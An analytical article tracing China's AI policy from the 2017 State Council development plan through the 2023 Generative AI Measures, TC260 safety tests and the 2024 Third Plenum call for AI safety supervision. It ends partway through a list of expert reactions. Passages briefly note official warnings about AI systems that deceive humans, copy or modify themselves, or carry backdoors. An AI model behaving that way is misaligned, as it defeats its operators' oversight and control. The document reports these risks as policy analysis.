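# China's AI policy from the 2017 development plan to safety supervision

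## The 2017 development plan and its clause on safety supervision

China's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of plans, laws, ministry rules, technical standards and decisions of the Communist Party. Its founding document is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 Plan), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. The plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system of AI safety supervision. Analysts have since disagreed about how much the policy changed, partly because the 2017 Plan already had a clause on safety supervision.

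### Rank, force and translation

Under the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee make laws. The State Council's administrative regulations rank below laws, and the rules of individual ministries rank below both. A ministry's rule may not add to anyone's obligations without a basis in a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Notices, opinions and similar papers are "regulatory documents", which according to the Library of Congress' *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2014) should not have the force of law. They can be recognized by the absence of a promulgating order signed by the premier or a minister.

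Party decisions are not part of this ranking, but they guide all of it. The Legislation Law puts lawmaking under Party leadership. In its reform programme of July 2024, known as the Third Plenum Decision, the Party's Central Committee demanded "full compliance with its orders and prohibitions" and called for major reforms to have a legal basis (*Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China*, 2024). A Party decision therefore normally reaches companies through a law or rule that a state body writes later. Technical standards matter because of how regulators use them. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) explains that a company must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and meet its standards before it can legally launch the model.

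Two Chinese words are hard to translate into English. *Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In the draft standard that CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, it covers both people's physical safety and the censorship of criticism of Party rule. *Jianguan* (监管) combines watching over something with managing it. Translators choose between "supervision", "regulation" and "oversight", and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, used "supervision and regulation" together in an interview with the China Media Project.

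### Targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

The 2017 Plan is a regulatory document by the Library of Congress's test. The State Council issued it as a notice to provincial governments, ministries and the institutions directly under the Council. The notice was dated 8 July 2017 and made public on 20 July. In the English version of the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the covering note ends "please carefully implement". Officials therefore had to act on the plan, but it imposed no obligations on companies.

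Most of the plan is about growth. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), which became the standard version among English readers, the State Council describes AI as a new focus of international competition, a new engine for the economy and a tool for maintaining social stability. It acknowledges that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms and trailed in high-end chips. The plan aimed to remedy these weaknesses in three stages.

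| By | Aim for the technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law, ethics and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the world's advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First system of AI laws, regulations, ethical norms and policies; a capability to assess and control AI safety |
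| 2030 | World-leading overall; the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | A more complete system of laws, regulations, ethical norms and policies |

The core industry was to grow nearly sevenfold in ten years, to about 150 billion dollars at the exchange rate of the time. The goals in the last column have deadlines but no criteria for judging whether they have been met. Safety assessment was due in 2025, five years before the promised lead in technology, so the State Council expected some control to be in place while the industry was still growing. But almost any set of rules would count as an "initial" legal system, and the 2030 stage has no separate safety goal.

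The plan's opening part includes a paragraph on risk. In it, the State Council warned of changes to employment, shocks to law and social ethics, violations of privacy and challenges to international norms, and asked for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. The paragraph doesn't give officials specific tasks for addressing these risks. Those are in the fifth of the plan's six parts.

### What the safety clause contains

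The clause is the fourth of six "guarantee measures", between one on technical standards and patents and one on training workers. The stated purpose of the group is the "healthy and rapid development" of AI. In the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the clause's heading is 建立人工智能安全监管和评估体系, "establish an AI safety supervision and evaluation system". The Third Plenum Decision uses 建立人工智能安全监管制度, which has the same first ten characters but does not mention evaluation. The shared phrase was seven years old when the Central Committee used it.

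The State Council began with the state's own interests. It directed officials to study how AI affects national security and the protection of secrets, and to improve a protective system of people, technology, equipment and management. It also directed them to build a mechanism for monitoring AI safety and giving early warning. The clause does not specify what the mechanism would monitor, what would count as a warning or which authority would run it.

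The plan next calls for forecasting and risk assessment. Officials were to concentrate on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term, to keep AI development within "safe and controllable" bounds. Both priorities concern how AI affects society when it works. This part of the plan does not mention AI systems escaping their operators' control or the use of AI to build weapons of mass destruction.

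The part on responsibility is more concrete. The State Council wanted an "open and transparent" supervision system that gave equal weight to two tiers, accountability for design and supervision of use. On a plain reading, developers would answer for how they built a system, whatever users later did with it, and an authority would also monitor the system in use. Supervision was to cover the whole process, from algorithm design through product development to application. It could therefore begin before there was a product to inspect, unlike supervision based only on complaints about finished products.

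Companies and industry bodies were also to discipline themselves, and the state was to punish more heavily those who abused data, violated privacy or acted unethically. A notice cannot create a penalty, so the heavier punishments also depended on later legislation. The clause also contains two instructions on cybersecurity, one about research and the other about protecting AI products and systems.

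The clause ends with testing, the item in it closest to a project that a ministry could fund and build. Officials were to set up a continuing evaluation of AI research, development and use, covering complexity, risk, uncertainty, interpretability (how far people can understand why a system produces a given result) and possible economic impact. They would need test methods and indicators, a test platform serving many fields, and a safety certification scheme. The plan's list of research platforms gives this some backing, since it includes one for testing the safety of algorithms, with its own models and tools.

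The first of the guarantee measures, on law and ethics, also addresses safety. In it, the State Council called for research on civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing and assigning responsibility, and faster work on safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots. It said the safety rules would lay a legal foundation for applying the technology rapidly.

### How analysts read the plan in 2017 and 2018

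Chinese officials presented the plan as a bid for leadership. In *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, Wang Zhigang, then vice minister of science and technology, called it a major step towards making China a global leader in science and technology. Foreign coverage focused on the same ambition.

The translators at DigiChina, a project on Chinese digital policy then at the think tank New America, were less enthusiastic. They published three short essays with their translation. In the first part of Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre put the plan in the tradition of central planning, in which the leadership identifies one fundamental tension in society and derives a series of smaller problems from it. Creemers thought the plan was closer to a wish list than to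 the Moon landing, which had a single clear objective. It had little on how to reach its goals beyond spending money, and some phrases were there only to soothe parts of the bureaucracy. Creemers also warned against dismissing the plan, because drafting such a document takes political capital and resources follow. In Creemers's view, the drafters were concerned with domestic problems, such as the cost of health care in an ageing country, rather than world domination.

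The safety clause may have been one of the soothing phrases Creemers describes. It is vague about who would do the supervising, which fits that reading. Its detail on testing and design accountability fits less well, since a drafter who only wanted to placate another ministry could have written only the heading.

Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group and Graham Webster of Yale Law School saw in the plan the influence of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing power and could stay relevant by linking AI to nearly every other research programme it ran. They doubted that government scientists would lead the field when private companies had the data and could pay for the talent. They called the recognition that AI needs legal and ethical principles "an uncommonly foresighted approach", but expected the rules to reflect the Chinese government's own ideology. They discussed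 the safety provisions only briefly, and the harm they singled out was job losses. Elsa Kania, the fourth translator, wrote about innovation, surveillance and the transfer of civilian advances to the military.

By February 2018, China was mobilising to carry out the plan. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, reported that the science ministry was leading an implementation office with 15 other agencies, and that three organisations from the People's Liberation Army had seats in it. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body, had announced an industry alliance of more than 200 companies. Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Chengdu and Wuhan had issued their own AI plans or strategies, and a development zone in Wuhan had set up a fund of 200 million yuan a year.

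Triolo and Goodrich saw the government as "riding a wave of private sector development" rather than as the main force behind China's AI development. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had invested in AI well before July 2017. Earlier national pushes, on the internet of things in 2008 and big data in 2013, had seemed to peter out, and Triolo and Goodrich left open whether this one would too. They also dismissed reports that China had already overtaken the United States.

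Supervision was a small part of the mobilisation. Triolo and Goodrich expected the CAC to deal mainly with law, regulation and standards, and to have less influence than the ministries that promote industry. The plan's advisory committee had 27 members, mostly engineers and computer scientists. In the list Triolo and Goodrich printed, one member specialises in cybersecurity and none in law or ethics. The industry ministry's three-year action plan of December 2017, available in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), had the same priorities. Its targets for 2020 were an average accuracy of 96% for Chinese speech recognition and a correct identification rate of more than 90% for face recognition in complex scenes. For safety, the ministry asked for an initial framework of "security assurance systems", without a numerical target.

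The 2030 goal, the money and the military uses got the attention. Triolo and Goodrich themselves listed the call for a regulatory environment among the plan's "less flashy goals". The closest reading of the safety clause came from outside China studies. In August 2017, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, retranslated the clause in a comment on a post by fortyeridania (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write. Dai complained that the DigiChina translators had used "security" for *anquan* throughout the clause without asking which sense the context called for.

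The word occurs eight times, counting the heading. Dai kept "security" for "national security" and for the two mentions of cybersecurity, wrote "safety and security" for the protective system, and changed the other four to "safety" or "safe". A reader of the DigiChina version would take "AI security supervision" for a measure to protect the state and its networks, while in Dai's version the clause is about whether AI systems are safe.

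Dai's case is strongest for the sentence on certification, which is surrounded by discussion of uncertainty and interpretability. It is weaker for the early-warning mechanism, which comes right after national security and state secrets. The DigiChina translators were also inconsistent, since they had translated the same four characters, 安全监管, as "safety supervision" in the measure on law and ethics. But "safety" can mislead too. In the standards that the China Media Project examined eight years later, *anquan* covers the protection of users, but political security has priority.

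In the measure on law and ethics, the State Council proposed international study of "robot alienation" (机器人异化) alongside safety supervision. The Chinese word for "alienation" is the one used for Marx's theory, and Dai found few examples of the full phrase outside the plan. Its meaning is unclear. Dai guessed that the drafters meant robots developing values alien to people's, while David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, passed on a friend's guess that they meant workers losing their jobs to robots.

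## From voluntary principles to binding rules on generative AI, 2019 to early 2024

The 2017 Plan had called for the first ethical norms by 2020, and the first documents that followed were voluntary. In June 2019 an expert committee set up by the Ministry of Science and Technology published eight governance principles for AI, including fairness, respect for privacy, shared responsibility and being "safe and controllable" (安全可控). In September 2021 the same committee issued ethical norms for everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. Under one norm, which went further than the 2017 safety clause, people should be free to stop an AI system at any time, so that AI always remains under human control. Neither document carried penalties, and no company had to show a regulator that it complied.

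### Recommendation algorithms and synthetic media

The binding rules came mainly from the CAC, which already policed what people read and post online. Its provisions on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022, govern the software that selects and ranks what users see in news feeds, video apps and online shops. The provisions gave users the right to switch off personalised recommendations and to ask for an explanation when an algorithm significantly affects their interests.

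The provisions also created the filing system that later rules reused. An operator must file its algorithm with the CAC if the algorithm has what *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls "public-opinion or mobilisation capability", meaning that the service could sway many people or get them to act together.

Rules on synthetic media followed on 10 January 2023. They cover "deep synthesis", the official name for the techniques behind deepfakes, in text and sound as well as video. Providers must label synthetic content, verify users' identities, and ensure that people consent before anyone edits their faces or voices. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the rules regulate services without banning the techniques. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) points out that the filing duty applies here too, under the same test of influence over the public.

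OpenAI released ChatGPT six weeks before the synthetic-media rules took effect. When the CAC began regulating chatbots, it already had a filing system, labelling rules and, from an older rule on online services, a security assessment. According to *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024), the next set of rules also carried over the CAC's inspection powers from the first two sets.

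### The Generative AI Measures

The CAC published draft rules on generative AI for comment on 11 April 2023. The final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Generative AI Measures), is dated 10 July and took effect on 15 August. Seven bodies issued it: the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) called it "a binding national regulation, not a law". It is a ministerial rule based on four statutes named in Article 1.

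Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in the translation AGORA reproduces, applies only to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Selling access through a programming interface counts as providing a service. Companies, universities and other institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. A laboratory could therefore train a model of any capability without filing it under the Measures, as long as the mainland public could not use it. The 2017 Plan had wanted supervision to begin with the design of the algorithm, but under the Measures regulators review the design only once a company wants to launch.

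Article 3 sets out the governing principle that the state gives equal weight to development and security (*anquan*) and manages services by category and grade, in a "tolerant and cautious" way.

The first duty on content is to uphold the "core socialist values", the Party's official list of twelve. Content may not incite subversion or separatism, harm the nation's image, promote terrorism or ethnic hatred, or be obscene. Providers must also prevent discrimination and respect privacy, reputation and intellectual property. Under Article 9 they bear the responsibility of a producer of online content, so a company is responsible for what its chatbot writes much as if it had written the text itself. Sun and Zeng point out in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that the extent of this responsibility is unclear, because users prompt the output.

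Providers must get training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for any personal information the data contains. They must also write clear labeling rules, train the workers who label the data, and spot-check the labels.

### What the final text softened

DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is a translation of the April draft, which readers can compare with the final version.

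| Matter | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Output "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take "effective measures" to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Unlawful output | Filter it and prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Promptly stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline for retraining |
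| Assessment and filing | All services offered to the public | Only services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No ban |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases that other laws do not cover | No fine in the Measures; regulators can warn, order corrections and suspend the service |

The changes on accuracy mattered most. A language model produces likely text and cannot guarantee that it is true, so every chatbot would have violated the draft rules. The final text instead requires providers to make an effort to improve accuracy. It also narrows the ban on "false information" to information that is both fake and harmful.

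Dropping the fine mattered less because the maximum was about 15,000 dollars, a trivial sum for a company like Baidu, and both versions allow regulators to apply the penalties in other laws. The final text also kept suspension, a far more damaging penalty. Sun and Zeng treat the assessment and filing duty as a counterweight to the lighter penalties, but the draft had already imposed that duty on every public service, so the final text was softer on this point too.

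Other changes made the rules stricter. Providers now had to report unlawful content to the authorities, and the CAC gained an explicit power to have foreign services blocked if they broke the rules. The wording of the bans on subversion, separatism and harm to national unity barely changed.

Lobbying and a signal from the Party leadership, both of which came between the versions, could explain the softening. Sun and Zeng attribute several changes to comments from legal experts, from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes tied to the industry ministry. On 28 April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's leading body of 24 members, met to discuss the economy. In one sentence of the published summary, it called first for attention to the development of 通用人工智能, then for an environment that favours innovation, and last for attention to preventing risks. The Chinese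 term can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", and the second is at least as likely so soon after ChatGPT's release.

The CAC approved the final text internally on 23 May, less than four weeks later. The timing is consistent with pressure from the leadership, but the comment period ran until 10 May, and the companies' objections would also explain the changes.

### How a company launches a chatbot

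In the spring of 2024, Article 17 of the Measures required a security assessment for any chatbot offered to the mainland public that could influence opinion. It also required the company to file the chatbot's algorithm under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. A chatbot only for the company's own staff was exempt. The Measures did not define which services could influence opinion, so a careful company would have assumed that its public chatbot could.

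On 29 February 2024 TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, released a manual for the assessment, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). TC260 wrote it to support the Measures and directs companies to follow it when they file, although it is not a law. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu AI were among the drafters and would face the tests themselves.

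If the company builds on another firm's model, that model must already be on file with the authorities. The company samples each source of training data and discards any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", a regulatory category that includes vulgar and sensational material. It then compiles a list of at least 10,000 keywords and three banks of test questions, and runs the tests.

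| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
| The chatbot's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | It refuses at least 95% |
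| Questions it should answer | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | It refuses at most 5% |

The company tests the answers three times, with human reviewers, keywords and a classifier (a model trained to sort content). Under the last row of the table, a model that refuses every question about China would fail, because the questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

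The company may run all these tests itself. Its legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for its legal side must sign the report, which the company submits to the regulator with its filing. TC260 lets a company report that it only partly meets the requirements if it explains why. The regulator then decides.

This is formally a filing, and the Measures set no criteria or time limit for accepting one, but it worked in practice as a licence. By 4 September 2023, three weeks after the Measures took effect and before the TC260 document existed, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and "received approval" to open their services to the public. Sun and Zeng could not tell whether all eleven had to file or some did so to be safe.

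After the launch, the company must label generated images and video, handle complaints and employ people to monitor the service. It must suspend service to a user who enters illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day. It must also repeat its own assessment after important updates to the model. Inspectors can ask it to explain its training data and algorithms.

### Growth, control and what "safety" covered

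Some analysts read the Measures mainly as help for the industry. In *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand* (2023), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argued that the government was "actively seeking to bolster" AI companies, contrary to the popular view that it was holding them back. She wrote in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the rules gave the public "little protective value" and worked more as signals, which showed companies and officials what the state intended and helped them coordinate.

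*Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) instead emphasizes "controlling content creation at the source". It treats the Measures and the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms as parts of one effort, since they govern, respectively, what machines write and what people see.

Comparing the two texts partly supports the view that regulators favored growth. They relaxed the draft's rules on accuracy, deadlines and fines, which were impossible to meet or merely irritating. These concessions did not reduce the Party's control over what chatbots tell people. Regulators kept the political limits on content and the check before launch, which TC260 made much more exact seven months later.

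Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) offer a related reading of the word *anquan*. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* concludes that China's rules "primarily target content-level and security-related harms" rather than catastrophes. It cites legal research that found an emphasis on content safety common to the three sets of rules, and an Asia Society paper that puts control of information first among the government's concerns. It also cites an article in *Science* that credits the rules with helping to create an "innovation- and openness-friendly institutional environment". Yue Zhu, who also worked on the 2026 paper, wrote that article with people from DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others. Both companies are subject to the rules.

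The list of risks in the TC260 document is a good test of the content reading, because companies have to check their data and their models against it. It has 31 entries:

- eight violations of core socialist values, from inciting subversion to obscenity
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation
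- two failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive services such as medical information and automatic control

"Content safety" describes nearly the whole list if it means the safety of what a model puts out. The entries describe bad text, images or data, and none mentions weapons or describes a system that acts against its operator's instructions. The label is too narrow if it means political censorship, because only eight entries fall under socialist values, and several of those, such as the promotion of terrorism, would worry most governments. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) found 20 distinct kinds of risk in the Generative AI Measures alone and called China's rules "fairly comprehensive".

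The weighting of the test questions also supports this reading. TC260 calls for at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups, socialist values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other risks. The first two groups therefore account for three quarters of the questions allotted by risk. The questions that a chatbot must refuse need to cover only those two groups.

In the same document, TC260 also told providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI and to be cautious about systems that may be able to deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. It named the use of AI to write malware or to create biological or chemical weapons as a further risk. AI safety researchers abroad had raised similar concerns, but the 2017 safety clause had mentioned none of them. This passage is in chapter 4, however, and the assessment covers only chapters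 5 to 8, so a company could pass without considering any of these risks.

Zhang and colleagues cite the passage as a precedent for mandatory tests of dangerous capabilities. They call the document a draft, although TC260 had released it in final form. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the document on 1 November 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, kept the 31 risks and the pass rates. It added checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and rules for models that run on a user's own device, but left out the passage's warning about long-term risks.

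## The Third Plenum's call for a safety supervision system, July 2024 to April 2025

On 18 July 2024, less than five months after TC260 released its manual for chatbots, the Central Committee adopted the Third Plenum Decision, a document of much higher rank that took up AI safety. The Party published it three days later. A plenum is a full meeting of the Central Committee, which serves for about five years. According to a commentary on the 2024 session by RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, since 1978, when a third plenum began China's market reforms, the Party has traditionally used the third plenum of each term to set the direction of reform.

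The Decision contains about 300 reform measures, due by 2029. *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, Bit Wise's guide for the newsletter ChinaTalk, called it an abstract document that sets priorities rather than specific targets. State bodies still have a political duty to carry out its orders. According to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024), the Party group that runs the national legislature's Standing Committee met the next day to study it and told the legislature's staff to start on the tasks it set. The Central Committee named seven laws to enact or amend, none of them on AI.

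### Half a sentence on public safety

The sentence on AI safety is 加强网络安全体制建设,建立人工智能安全监管制度. In the official English version, the first half promises stronger cybersecurity and the second half promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) translates the second half more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." "Regulation" implies rules that companies must obey, which "oversight" does not, and *jianguan* (监管) can mean either. The Party's translators chose "safety" for *anquan* (安全), although the same word means "security" in the first half of the sentence.

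The sentence is in a subsection on public security, within the Decision's part on national security. The Central Committee first covers emergency response and disaster relief, then food and drug safety, and then biosafety, for which it wants monitoring, early warning and risk control. Cybersecurity and AI follow. The Decision mentions AI in three other places.

| Part of the Decision | What the Central Committee promised | Chinese verb |
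|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Better policies for strategic industries, with AI one of eight | 完善, improve |
| Cyberspace and public opinion | Better mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI | 完善, improve |
| International cooperation | More multilateral platforms in AI, energy, tax and other fields | 加强, strengthen |
| Public security | A system of AI safety supervision | 建立, establish |

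Safety took up half a sentence in a document of about 50 pages, in which AI was "not a central focus", according to Bit Wise, but the choice of verbs gives it more weight. The Central Committee called for improving the controls on generative AI but establishing safety supervision, so it apparently regarded them as different things and thought the supervision did not yet exist. Xi Jinping had reportedly told the drafters to leave out reforms already under way, which would support this reading, though NPC Observer found that they did not always comply. The 2017 safety clause had also used "establish".

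### What the study guide adds

The Party explained its call for AI safety supervision in a book of questions and answers for officials, part of which is available in English as CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. Two publishing houses, one under the Party's propaganda department and one under its personnel department, compiled the book. The answer to question 97 gives three reasons for supervising AI safety: the speed of AI development, the quality of economic growth, and China's role in global governance.

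Under the first reason, the compilers listed the same four harms as the 2017 Plan, in the same order and almost the same words, from changes in employment to challenges to international norms. They described large models and generative AI as breakthroughs but named no danger specific to them. They also cited Xi on the need to assess potential risks and keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable". The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* quoted nearly the same formula from an earlier Party meeting, in 2023.

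The passage on growth went further than the 2017 Plan. Officials were to learn from past cases of "development first, governance later" and to stop pursuing "extensive growth at the expense of safety". Extensive growth (粗放增长) is an economic term for growth from using more resources rather than using them better. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) translated it as "uninhibited growth", which sounds more like a warning about runaway technology. The compilers wanted development and governance to proceed together. Officials were to study where the technology was heading, look for the loopholes and blind spots in each "disruptive innovation", and deal with them promptly.

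The guide doesn't assign this work to any organization or define any powers, such as a right to inspect a model or stop its release. It also doesn't set a threshold for which models the system would cover. Prestige is one of its stated motives. Under the third reason, the guide points to American standards, European rules and the British AI summit of 2023, and calls for China to help lead global governance.

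It is unclear how closely the wording reflects Xi's own views. The Economist wrote that Xi was said to have edited the guide personally. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, said in *AI Policy in China* that Xi and other top leaders had co-edited the official study materials. CSIS credits only teams at the two publishers.

### Rival readings of the sentence

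In a social media thread that Bit Wise quoted, Sheehan immediately called the sentence "the clearest indication we've seen" that concern about AI safety had reached the top leaders and that they meant to act on it. Sheehan's August 2024 essay bases this reading mainly on where the sentence appears. The Central Committee had listed AI among large-scale threats to the public and had dealt with generative AI elsewhere, so Sheehan was confident that "safety" here did not refer to what chatbots write.

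The official commentaries were less clear. Sheehan found that one explainer listed broad social harms like those in the study guide, but not the extreme risks that Western researchers discuss. An opinion piece in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came closer to those risks by calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable. Sheehan concluded that the Party planned to act but that outsiders could not yet tell which risks it meant to address.

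Others read more into the sentence. The Economist called it Xi's "clearest signal yet" that he took seriously the "doomers", people who fear that AI could destroy humanity, and suggested that restrictions on research might follow. The China Media Project wrote that AI safety had "moved rapidly up the Party's agenda", and connected the sentence with the first Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published in September 2024. It traced the idea of a supervision system to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, but the State Council had used almost the same phrase in 2017, in a lower-ranking document.

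Hutong Research disagreed in *Resolution Articulates Continuity with Incremental Reforms* (2024), concluding that Beijing still saw AI governance "from a content-centric lens". The rules in force at the time support this view, since they dealt mostly with AI systems' output. The separate promise on generative AI counts against it, because if the Central Committee had meant content by safety supervision, it would have had little reason to raise the matter twice, under different headings and with different verbs.

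It is harder to rule out that the sentence is mainly about cybersecurity, because the drafters put cybersecurity and AI safety together in it. *Anquan* also has several political uses. As late as 2026, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on a speech by Xi noted that the word may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The CAC, which handles both cybersecurity and online content, also commented on the plenum soon afterwards. In an August 2024 interview covered in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, its director, Zhuang Rongwen, spoke of developing models and computing power while using standards to maintain minimum safety requirements.

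Some analysts paid more attention to the Decision's economic purpose. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) described Xi as frustrated by slow innovation and using the plenum to speed it up. Zhang and Li (2025), two economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, saw no conflict between the economic and safety aims. Their paper, *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, called safety supervision both an unavoidable response to risk and a first step toward releasing new economic growth. They wanted the state to lead, with markets and communities also taking part.

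The sentence's placement is the best available evidence, and it supports Sheehan's narrower claim that the Party had begun to treat AI as a matter of public safety. It doesn't show that the leaders feared a catastrophe, because the same list includes food and medicines, which governments everywhere supervise with routine inspections and licences.

### The scientists who pressed the issue

Sheehan attributes the change partly to scientists. Several of China's most senior computer scientists had been warning about advanced AI before the plenum. Academics fill many of the Chinese government's advisory bodies, and company executives have less say in public debate than in the United States.

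Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory and gave the Politburo its first lecture on AI in 2018, co-wrote a 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work. Gao and the co-authors argued that if a system keeps improving itself until it far surpasses people, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without enough countermeasures.

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, became the most prominent voice. In a paper in October 2023, Yao joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, in warning of human extinction and asking large companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In March 2024, Yao and other Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and signed an agreement on red lines that AI developers should not cross. The head of the Chinese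 AI company Zhipu also signed it.

Influence is easiest to trace through Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who also signed the October 2023 paper. Xue chaired the science ministry committee that wrote the 2021 ethical norms, which required that AI always remain under human control. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated that requirement two years later. Xue also had access to the leadership, having lectured at three Politburo study sessions on subjects other than AI, most recently on emergency management in 2019, according to an anonymous analysis in ChinaTalk.

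Other evidence is weaker. In June 2024 Xi sent Yao a letter, which The Economist described as praise for Yao's work on AI. But *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), an interview with Sheehan, describes the letter as congratulating Yao on 20 years of working in China. Asked how well the leaders understood AI, Sheehan said that "we don't really know" and that any influence from Yao had to be inferred. The scientists also disagreed about how urgent safety work was. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, Gao called general AI a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, head of the Shanghai AI Lab, wanted to shift research towards safety immediately.

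Concern for national power gave the leaders another reason to take an interest in AI. Colville quotes Sheehan as saying that from about the time of the Generative AI Measures, they stopped treating AI as a public opinion issue to be left to the CAC and began treating it as a matter of national power. Sheehan also cites a saying common among Chinese policy advisers that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

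### The Politburo session of April 2025

In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at a summit in Paris and presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). On 25 April, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. At these sessions, an expert lectures and Xi then speaks. ChinaTalk explained that the sessions usually spread the leader's settled views and seldom introduce new policy, though some have preceded action.

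The study session's official subject was how to strengthen AI's development and *jianguan*. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of the Chinese report, translates *jianguan* as "supervision", while Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) uses "regulation". Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities but also "unprecedented risks and challenges". He wanted faster work on laws, policies and ethical rules, and systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

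Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* noted that no earlier Chinese government statement had called AI's risks unprecedented, and ranked the three systems among the most specific safety mechanisms in any high-level document. But the State Council had already asked for monitoring and early warning in 2017. The Decision's main addition was emergency response, which brought the treatment of AI closer to that of epidemics and industrial accidents. The Decision also called for monitoring and early warning in biosafety, in the sentence before the one on AI.

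In CSET's translation, one of the six paragraphs summarising Xi's speech is about risk, one is about international cooperation, and the other four are mostly about building and using AI. Only one sentence is solely about chips and software. In it, Xi wanted China to master high-end chips and basic software and build an "autonomously controllable" system from them, meaning one free of foreign dependence. But self-reliance appears in both the headline and the opening summary, where the only mention of safety is the summary's phrase about development in a "beneficial, safe, and fair direction".

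The specialists who commented in Webster and Loke's *Forum*, a DigiChina collection, drew different conclusions:

- Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the speech Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date" and expected regulation soon.
- Paul Triolo saw a direct response to American controls on chip exports.
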